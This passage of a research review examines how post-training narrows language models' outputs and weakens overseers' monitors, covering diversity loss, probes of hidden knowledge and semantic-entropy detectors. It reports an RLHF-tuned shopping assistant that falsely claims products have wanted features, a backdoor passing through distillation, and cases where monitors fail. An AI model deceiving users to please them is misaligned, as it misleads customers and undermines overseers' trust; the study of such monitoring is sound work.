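Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data largely determine when the variety disappears, because the two lines share a recipe but lose variety at different stages. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since the Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model. The first round of fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the variety, and the second restored part of it, leaving Instruct's loss at 38 percent. Nobody fine-tuned the base model on the Instruct data alone, so the experiment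 can't show whether broad data would have preserved more variety from the start, or whether fine-tuning a narrow model on almost any new data restores some of it. The preference data also differed between the lines, and DPO had less variety left to remove from Think.

Other possible confounds matter less. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. This lowered the base model's score by 11 percent, so the real losses are if anything a little larger. Six benchmarks overlapped noticeably with the training data, but the other nine showed the same pattern.

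### More varied words, fewer meanings

On a story-writing task, the Think line's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This can happen because 16 stories can tell nearly the same plot in different words. The wording score counts the distinct short phrases across all 16 answers, relative to the number expected in that much text. Repetition within a story therefore lowers the score, even if the stories have little in common. If the base model repeats itself in this way, part of the rise may come from less repetition. Wording also doesn't become more varied on every task, since the score fell from 0.45 to 0.32 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

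An auditor who judges variety by eye could easily miss this kind of narrowing, since the answers don't look like copies.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning built the Think models' narrow range of answers into their weights. A model that always reasons in the same way will tend to reach the same answer, so they tested whether the reasoning text was the cause. They inserted an empty reasoning block so that the models had to answer at once. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped from 93 to 75 percent, but semantic diversity barely moved, from 0.051 to 0.052.

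The paper's own figures show an exception for summarization. When the final Think model answered without reasoning, the diversity of its summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and its summaries of news stories also became more varied. The summaries became worse, however. An automatic judge preferred only 13 percent of the Reddit summaries to a reference summary, down from 38 percent with reasoning, so much of the recovered variety may consist of bad summaries. On the other 12 tasks, diversity moved by less than 0.06 in either direction. The diversity scores cover only final answers, so the reasoning itself may vary more than the answers do.

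### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A model that stops making mistakes also gives less varied answers. To distinguish this effect from a loss of variety among the right answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both for all 16 answers and for only the right ones. If tuning removed only errors, the first score would fall and the second would stay the same.

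The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column is the drop among right answers divided by the drop among all answers.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Diversity, all answers | Diversity, right answers | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 45 → 82 | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 48 → 71 | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
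| GSM8K | 52 → 80 | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 19 → 38 | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 23 → 43 | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 18 → 81 | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues put the share of genuine narrowing at 83 percent on IFEval, 57 to 64 percent on the mathematics tasks and under 10 percent on HumanEval. Only their figure for MBPP, 38 percent, is far from the one in the table. The score for right answers also excludes problems with fewer than two right answers. The base model got few HumanEval programs right, so its score covers a small and probably easier set of problems.

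On HumanEval, an overseer loses little, because most of what disappeared was broken code. If the model now writes broken code less often, samples that rarely contain it accurately show how the model will behave. The errors did carry some information about how unsure the model was, but that is hardly a reason to want them back. The mathematics results are milder than their percentages suggest, because there was little variety to lose. The base model's right answers to a GSM8K problem amounted to about 1.7 distinct ones, and the Think model's to 1.3. IFEval is different, because a request such as "write a poem without commas" has countless good answers, and tuning made many of them rare.

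The most worrying results are on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The Instruct model was slightly less accurate than the base model, at 8 percent against 10. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the 16 fell much further, from 28.5 to 19.6 percent. Taking the most common answer lowered accuracy for most versions, because that answer was often the misconception. An overseer who samples the Instruct model on these questions to find out whether it can produce the truth will fail more often than with the base model, with no gain in accuracy to make up for it.

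A fall in diversity means little, then, until one knows what happened to accuracy and to the variety among right answers.

### Solving more problems in fewer ways

The usual evidence on whether reinforcement learning removes alternatives is pass@$k$, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that base models overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts, which suggests that training made some workable solutions too rare to find.

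Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that the effect of reinforcement learning on pass@32 depended on whether supervised fine-tuning came first. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied different kinds of post-training to its intermediate checkpoints. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning straight from a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so the model could solve problems that it previously could not solve in 32 attempts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly while pass@1 kept rising. They suspect that a model which has already seen solutions to the training questions refines those instead of exploring.

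This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to sharpen the output distribution, but it covers only small models, mathematics and at most 32 attempts, and the dispute is largely about more attempts than that. The untrained checkpoints also needed eight worked examples in the prompt, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always cause sharpening either. With about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, it beat both other methods on pass@32.

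The Olmo 3 models trained only by reinforcement learning are consistent with this. On MATH-Algebra, they solved 77 to 81 percent of problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 76 percent for the base model. But they may have kept 93 percent of their variety partly because training changed them so little. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50 to 61 percent, close to the base model's 52. One variant, trained for longer on code, improved much more on HumanEval, where 66 percent of its programs were correct. Its answers overall were slightly more varied than the base model's, but diversity among its correct answers was 0.071, against 0.123 for the base model.

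Pass@$k$ can't detect a loss like that, because one right answer counts as much as five different ones. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose measuring the chance that two right answers are different solutions:

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of right answers that use solution $c$. Suppose again that A and C are both right. In the base distribution they have probabilities 0.60 and 0.10, so two sampled right answers use different solutions 24 percent of the time. After the gradient training described earlier, A has probability 0.963 and C has 0.023, and two sampled right answers use different solutions less than 5 percent of the time. Pass@8 is above 99.9 percent both before and after training.

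To apply the measure, d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of task and three training algorithms. The number of Python problems, out of 128, that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 before training to as few as 22 after it.

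The most capable models have very little of this variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but 95 percent of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. In several domains, 512 attempts per problem still missed most of the known solutions. A solution with a 0.6 percent chance per attempt would appear at least once in 512 attempts 95 percent of the time, so most of the missing ones must be rarer than that. The experiment included no base version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't show how much of the repetition is due to post-training.

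### Contested questions

Filtering out wrong answers doesn't help when people disagree about which answers are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues used PRISM to test contested topics, the Think and Instruct lines both lost 78 percent of the base model's semantic diversity. If the lost answers expressed minority views, no gain in accuracy could make up for losing them.

The score can't show whether the alternative answers survived, because sixteen nearly identical answers would look collapsed even if each set out both sides of a dispute. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether one answer implied or contradicted another. Contradictions still outweighed implications in the Think model's answers but no longer did in the Instruct model's, so the Instruct model probably lost some variety in opinion as well as wording. The researchers couldn't tell whether the Think model's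 contradictions reflected different positions or incoherence.

Opinion surveys provide a better check, because the actual spread of views is known. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from US opinion surveys in the role of 100 people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. When they asked the same persona the same question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the persona–question pairs. Many real people fit each description, and they disagree, so a single fixed answer leaves out the group's minority views, even though any one person might answer just as consistently.

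Jang and colleagues compared the pooled answers with the real survey results using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.46. The distance fell to 0.22 when they dropped the personas and asked the model directly what share of the public would choose each option. GPT-4o therefore still has information about minority opinions that hardly appears in its answers as the personas, although 0.22 is a sizable error.

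### Asking for the alternatives

In the programming-contest test, raising the temperature made bad tokens more likely along with good ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found a similar problem in open-ended writing. They had a second model judge which next tokens could lead to an acceptable text, and found acceptable tokens far down the ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones. When they allowed only acceptable tokens for the first two steps of an answer, semantic diversity rose from 0.25 to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. The scores varied widely between prompts, but the result suggests that good alternatives are still in the distribution and that the difficulty is picking them out. The paper leaves open how much of the mixing comes from post-training.

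Asking for a list avoids much of the problem. Once the model has written A, repeating it would be a poor continuation, so the probability shifts to the remaining answers. Suppose the model never repeats itself and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining answers the same. In the cubed distribution, B has a 93 percent chance of following A, and D is certain to appear by the fourth item. Sampling answers independently would take about 1,860 attempts on average to produce D.

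Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed to counter the effects of typicality bias, asks the model to give a probability with each answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether asking for probabilities helps by comparing a plain request to list every possible answer, the same request with probabilities, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The scores are for 50 answers. For questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, the score is the percentage of valid answers found. For open-ended questions, it also reflects quality and is a percentage of the best possible score.

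| Questions and model | Plain list | List with probabilities | Original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, Llama 8B | 88.6 | 89.8 | 79.2 |
| Fixed answers, GPT-4o | 89.8 | 84.3 | 68.6 |
| Open-ended, Llama 8B | 10.0 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Open-ended, GPT-4o | 11.0 | 8.7 | 7.3 |

The plain list did about as well or better in every row, so the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers at once. Across 18 open models and a set of real user requests, asking for a list instead of one answer at a time raised the average number of distinct answers among 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Later items in a list also tended to be worse. An auditor may not mind the lower quality, since even a clumsy version of a dangerous answer shows that the model can produce it.

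A list is much weaker evidence of how often the model would give each answer unprompted. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. It correctly repeated the figures from the prompt when asked to describe that distribution, but it picked A in all 200 calls when asked to choose. An auditor who relied on the description would have expected B about 60 times.

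## Does the model still hold knowledge that its answers no longer show?

GPT-4o could describe a distribution that it failed to sample from, so a different prompt was enough to recover the information. In other cases the information doesn't appear in the answers at all, and an overseer has to look for it in the model's activations.

The usual test is to fit a new probe for a property on each version of a model, before and after tuning, and compare the probe's accuracy with that of the version's own answers. If both get worse, tuning has probably damaged the representation, the way the activations encode the property. If only the answers get worse, the information is still there and tuning has changed the readout, the computation that turns the representation into an answer. Each version needs a new probe because an old one can fail simply because the information has moved within the activations.

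### The limits of a probe

A probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but the model may never use it. A probe that beats the model's answers also doesn't prove that the logits have lost the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows this with a small example. Suppose the right answer is "no" or "yes" equally often, and the last activations encode it perfectly. The logit of "no" is always 0, and the logit of "yes" is −2 when the right answer is "no" and −1 when it is "yes". The model's top answer is always "no", so it is wrong half the time, while the probe is always right. But the probability of "yes" is 0.12 when the right answer is "no" and 0.27 when it is "yes", so anyone who can see the probabilities can also tell which answer is right.

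One experiment tested whether the final activations of Pythia-1.4B, a small base model, hold knowledge that its logits don't show. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names, added some filler and then asked for one name's task. On 193 questions that the model got wrong, a classifier trained on the logits of the candidate answers did about as well as one trained on the final activations. Both were right less than a fifth of the time, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. In another experiment, six models tracked a variable through a Python program. Probes often recovered the value when the answer was wrong, but never did better than the models' logits. An overseer with full logits may therefore not need a probe in such cases, but one who sees only samples would miss the information.

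### Facts that a model almost never states

Factual questions give stronger evidence that activations can hold more knowledge than the output distribution shows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each fact, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. The score can be the answer's probability, the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked, or the output of a probe on the model's activations.

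For example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Ranking the candidates by probability put the right answer first in 3 of 8 pairs. Asking the model whether each candidate was true got 5 of 8 pairs right, and the probe got all 8. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, although it produced "Volvo".

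On average, the probe measured 40 percent more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. On 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked a right answer that the model had never given above every wrong one. Choosing the candidate with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, and adding the missing right answers to the candidates would have raised it to 32.0 percent. All three models had gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether post-training created the gap.

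A better prompt can bring out some of this knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested larger models without using their activations. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the Wikipedia text leading up to each one. When asked directly, without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. These figures rest on different standards. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four questions about it, including two reversed questions that asked for the subject of the original sentence. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

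Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, checked OLMo 2 models against their published training data. On rare facts, probes scored 84 percent and the models' answers scored 54 percent, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But probes also scored higher than answers on events after the models' release, at 51 to 64 percent against 33 to 44 percent. The models couldn't have known about these events, so part of the 30-point gap on rare facts probably comes from how the researchers measured probes and answers.

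### Did a person or an AI write it?

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of models before and after tuning. Laubrock asked six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their tuned versions, whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. The texts were chat messages, segments of newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Since the whole text is in the prompt, a wrong answer can't come from failing to recall a fact.

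Laubrock measures how well answers or probes separate the two kinds of text with d′, a rescaled AUC:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

Here $z$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the AUC compares AI texts' scores for "AI" with those of human texts. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. A negative d′ means that human texts tend to get the higher score. A bias toward one answer can't make d′ negative, because it shifts the scores of all texts alike.

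Newly fitted probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' answers mostly had a d′ near zero, and some were below zero even before tuning. Tuning lowered the answers' d′ by an average of 0.34 (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would lower the AUC of a model that was purely guessing from 0.5 to about 0.40.

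The drop appeared in 14 of 18 comparisons between a tuned model and its base version, though two of the six model families hardly changed on average. Over three wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with every wording. These figures come from the log-probabilities of the two answer words. In most conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts, so a user who saw only the answers would often not have noticed a change.

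This knowledge is fairly shallow. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the texts at least as well as the probes did, so an overseer could detect these AI texts without examining the model's internals. That makes it more striking that the models' answers didn't reflect this information.

At the tokens of the text, the representation hardly changed. Probes fitted on one version of a model worked almost as well on another, although many scored too close to perfect on the longer texts to reveal a small change. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, some information degraded. Newly fitted probes there lost between 0.38 and 0.90 of d′ on at least one kind of text in four of the six families. They could still separate the texts, but an overseer who probes only the last token may underestimate what the model represents about the text.

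### Finding where tuning changed the readout

To locate the change, Laubrock used model stitching, which runs the lower layers of one version of a model and the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the answers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, had a d′ of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the tuned one had a d′ of 0.59, and the reverse hybrid had −0.50. The difference therefore lay in the early layers, so the change was not confined to the final step of wording an answer. But both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so stitching itself also affects the scores.

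Activation patching replaces a model's activations at chosen tokens with those from another version of the model. At layer 16, swapping the text's activations between the base and tuned versions barely affected either version's answers. Swapping the activations of the question and answer cue after the text raised the tuned Apertus model to 0.41 and lowered the base model to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at that layer. At lower layers, the text's activations accounted for part of the difference between versions in Apertus but none of it in OLMo 2, so tuning probably changed Apertus's representation of the text somewhat as well as the readout.

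### Negated statements

Tuning had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." At the last token, new probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model before and after tuning, with a d′ between 4.31 and 4.54, the maximum for this test. Several base models nevertheless answered badly, and tuning fixed their answers. The table shows the d′ of the answers before and after tuning.

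| Model | Authorship of textbook summaries | Truth of negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.01 → 0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

The Gemma base models gave the two answer words little probability on the negated statements, so their figures for those statements are less reliable. OLMo 3's rise on authorship is also less reliable. Two base models already answered the negated statements perfectly, so they had no errors to repair.

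Another probe suggests why some base models failed. Laubrock trained it on plain statements and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it ranked them backwards. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly.

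Patching also showed that fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. Copying only the statement's activations from the tuned model into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82 percent of the repair. A probe at the last token could not reveal this change because it was perfect both before and after fine-tuning. In the other three models that Laubrock tested this way, the statement's activations transferred at most 19 to 45 percent of the repair, depending on the model.

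### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. To find where a model stores facts, they patched activations from a true statement into a false one and recorded which ones pushed the answer toward "true". The maps for the base and tuned Llama models were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Patching activations from the base model into the tuned one nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Tuning seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model can't use.

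Newly fitted probes could tell true statements from false ones about as well after tuning as before it. Across six sets of statements, their accuracy changed by between −4 and +14 percentage points from the base Llama model to the fully tuned one.

Refusal was different, because tuning had largely built a new mechanism for it. Du and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing the tuned model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 1 percent, while removing the direction found in the base model cut them only to 95 percent. Studying refusal in the base model therefore reveals little about refusal in the tuned one.

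To explain the change in confidence after tuning, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which scale the logits without changing their order, much as temperature does. The base and tuned models shared most of these neurons, with similar weights, so they concluded that the neurons don't explain the change. If tuning had sharpened the output distribution through them, an overseer would know where to look to reverse it. The comparison doesn't show whether the same neurons fire more strongly after tuning.

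Ravulapalli and Chadha found that supervised fine-tuning brought OLMo 2 7B's answers closer to what a probe could read. In their test with names and tasks, fine-tuning cut wrong answers from 194 to 58 out of 400, and the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the model's probabilities rose from 0.37 to 0.67. Probe accuracy also rose, from 79 to 95 percent, so a better representation may explain part of the improvement in the answers. Later stages of tuning changed little.

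### Does hidden knowledge pass to a student?

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it further to match the outputs of a model that had seen only English. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but when the researchers trained both on Korean, the model that had already seen Korean learned it much faster, because its weights still held something useful about the language. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

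They then used existing methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model and distilled the result into new students, again with random starting weights. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and the same was generally true of multiplication and division. Distilling a suppressed model can therefore remove the remaining knowledge, and an overseer who probes the student won't find what the teacher still holds. But a commercial student usually starts from a pretrained model, so it may already have the knowledge.

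When the teacher can still use the knowledge, some of it can pass to a student through unrelated text, as preferences do in subliminal learning. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned a numerical task, and a student trained on the teacher's logits over unrelated text learned part of it. The student's predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the right answers, compared with 92 percent for the teacher. Training on the teacher's sampled tokens alone failed to transfer the task. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the teacher refuse, similarly passed weakly through sampled text and much more strongly through logits.

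Knowledge of benchmark questions passed to student models through sampled text. One small Gemma student improved from 29.3 to 35.9 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. If this was the 198-question version, the student answered only 13 more questions correctly, but every student in the experiment improved.

### When the gap widens and when it closes

Laubrock's results suggest that tuning narrows the gap between what a model represents internally and what it answers when the training data include examples of the judgment in question, and can widen that gap when they don't. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but Laubrock found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text.

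To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news article. Some runs used correct labels and others random ones. The table shows the d′ of the answers after fine-tuning.

| Test texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same sources | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
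| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on the first three kinds of text but made them worse on the chat messages. A probe fitted to news articles in the base model also ranked the chats backwards, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. The training seems to have taught the models to look for signs of AI-written news, which are misleading in a chat. Newly fitted probes could still separate the chats almost as well as before. An overseer therefore can't assume training that closes the gap on one kind of text will close it on another. The experiment also doesn't explain the original decline, because the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce it.

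A reward can directly widen the gap between what a model knows and what it answers if it favors answers that differ from the model's own estimate of the truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a Llama 3 8B shopping assistant before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The share of replies claiming that a product had a feature the customer wanted rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when the product lacked the feature, and from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when the assistant had no information about it. They also estimated what the model "believed" from its token probabilities on separate multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. They didn't use a probe, so an overseer could find this discrepancy by asking the question in another format.

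Reinforcement learning for one skill may also widen the gap between what a model knows and what its answers show in another. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on code. Over 2,400 training steps, its accuracy in recalling which task belonged to which name fell from 59 to 51 percent, while a newly fitted probe showed no clear trend. But in another of their measurements during code training, the accuracy of new probes fell from 86 to 79 percent, so the representation may have degraded too.

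While a reasoning model is working through a question, its activations can reveal its final answer before its written reasoning does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS to predict their final answers while the models were still reasoning. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, well before another model could tell from the written reasoning. On the harder GPQA questions, the probes had a much smaller lead, because their accuracy also started low and rose as the reasoning went on. On the MMLU questions, cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer also revealed the model's choice early, so an overseer can often get this information without access to the activations.

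## Do monitors that read probabilities or repeated samples get worse?

An overseer who can't read a model's activations has to rely on its token probabilities or on repeated samples. Developers use these to catch false answers, to have one model score another's work, and to estimate how often a model will produce something harmful. Sharpening should affect all these monitors, but very few studies have run the same monitor on a model before and after tuning. Most tested only tuned models, so they can show where a monitor fails but not whether tuning caused the failure.

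### Detecting false answers

The cheapest detector averages the entropy of the output distribution over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

A high average suggests that the model was guessing, but the average can rise just as much when the model splits its probability between two wordings of the same fact.

Semantic entropy gets around this by comparing meanings. The overseer samples $N$ answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$, and calculates

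$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|C_k|}{N} \log_2 \frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and seven answers mean Sydney and three mean Canberra. The semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, so a monitor could flag the question. If all ten answers mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as if all ten meant Canberra. Some versions weight each answer by its probability, but they still give zero when all the answers have the same meaning.

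Sharpening makes unanimous samples much more common. In the four-answer example, cubing the probabilities raises the chance that all ten samples are A from 0.6 percent to 47 percent. The entropy of the answer token also falls but stays above zero, so a detector that reads token probabilities can still distinguish this question from one where the model is more certain, even when ten samples can't.

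### When every sample agrees

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's samples formed a single cluster when its answer was wrong. It tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4. This happened for 39 percent of the questions the models got wrong on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, and 99 percent on Financial Summaries, a set of invented financial texts with easily confused names and figures.

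They also tested a token-based score called TopK, which adds the average token entropy, calculated from the few most likely tokens the provider returns, to the variance of the samples' average log-probabilities. Among questions with a single cluster, the median TopK score was higher for false answers than for true ones on six of seven datasets. But between 21 and 56 percent of the false answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for true ones. With an uninformative score, 50 percent would fall below that median, so the token signal was useful on some datasets and absent on others.

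The table shows how well each score detected GPT-5.4's false answers, as an AUC over all questions.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten checks | 0.500 | 0.812 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.481 | 0.745 |
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.721 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.624 | 0.709 |
| Long questions on regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.685 |
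| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.630 |
| Financial Summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 |

For GPT-5.4, the provider returned only one log-probability per token, so the entropy term is zero and the TopK figures in the table come entirely from differences between the samples' log-probabilities. In a separate test on the finance and law questions, using three candidates per token instead of one raised the AUC from 0.621 to 0.721.

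Some of the unanimity may be an artifact of the clustering. Pawar and colleagues put answers in the same cluster if their embeddings were similar enough. In one of their examples, the false answer differs from the right one only in the year, so the two could easily end up in the same cluster, which would hide the disagreement. A variant of semantic entropy that uses the degree of similarity instead of clusters had an AUC of 0.750 on Financial Summaries with GPT-5.4, but only 0.468 with GPT-4.1-mini.

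An overseer with the full logits has another option. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, replace probabilities with the raw scores of the sampled tokens. For $n$ samples in one cluster, the uncertainty is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of token $t$ in sample $i$. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability the same. Ma and colleagues cite studies in which this level was higher for inputs that resembled the training data, so a low level may be a sign that the model is on unfamiliar ground.

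They tested the score on a Qwen and an ERNIE model with Chinese and English trivia. On questions where every sample had the same meaning, the score had an AUC between 0.589 and 0.667, while semantic entropy had 0.5. They compared it only with semantic entropy, so ordinary token entropy might have done as well. The training loss also depends only on probabilities, so nothing directly ties the level of the logits to familiarity, and tuning could shift that level.

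Long answers are harder to monitor because they mix true and false statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, looked for invented names, dates and citations in the answers of a tuned Llama 3.3 70B. An adapted version of semantic entropy detected them with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.87 for a linear probe on the activations. Only the probe was trained on labeled examples, so the gap doesn't measure how much information the output distribution had lost.

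### The same detector before and after tuning

*The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, to test whether tuning makes the answers unanimous. All ten answers fell into a single cluster on 1.0 percent of questions for the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5 percent for its tuned version. In a Mistral model, this share rose from 0 to 1.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0 percent after DPO. In Tulu 3, a tuned Llama model, it was only 0.5 percent after all stages of training.

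The figure of 28.5 percent depends heavily on the method. The study grouped answers by the pairs of adjacent characters they shared, so if a base model states one fact in ten ways, its answers may form ten clusters. When models trained to judge whether one text implies another grouped the answers instead, the tuned Qwen model's answers formed a single cluster on only 6 to 9 percent of questions. The study also cut answers off at 40 tokens, and raising that limit to 200 on a subset of 50 questions lowered the single-cluster rate from 32 to 8 percent.

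The study did not measure any detector's AUC on a base model. On the tuned Qwen model, token entropy had an AUC of 0.603 on unanimous questions, where semantic entropy necessarily scores 0.5. But semantic entropy reached only 0.572 on the other questions, so unanimity explains only part of its weakness. TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test because its questions tend to make models repeat falsehoods confidently. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports semantic entropy AUCs on TriviaQA of 0.884 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.752 with Gemma 3 4B.

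Studies that compare detectors across training stages disagree. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) compares Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning with versions further trained with RLHF or DPO. It measures how much a model's accuracy improves when its most uncertain answers are discarded. On TriviaQA, the measure got worse after RLHF, but the effect varied between tasks. DPO improved the measure in fewer cases than RLHF did, which the paper tentatively attributes to the squeezing effect.

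*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in Qwen3. At every size, and with all three uncertainty methods tested, the tuned models had lower calibration errors and higher AUCs than the base models. By contrast, He and colleagues had found higher calibration errors in every tuned Llama model. The clearest loss is in Li and colleagues' results, where the ranking of first-token confidence reversed after further reinforcement learning on an already tuned model. An overseer can't predict from the kind of training alone whether a detector will improve or get worse, so they have to test it on the tuned model.

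### Models as judges

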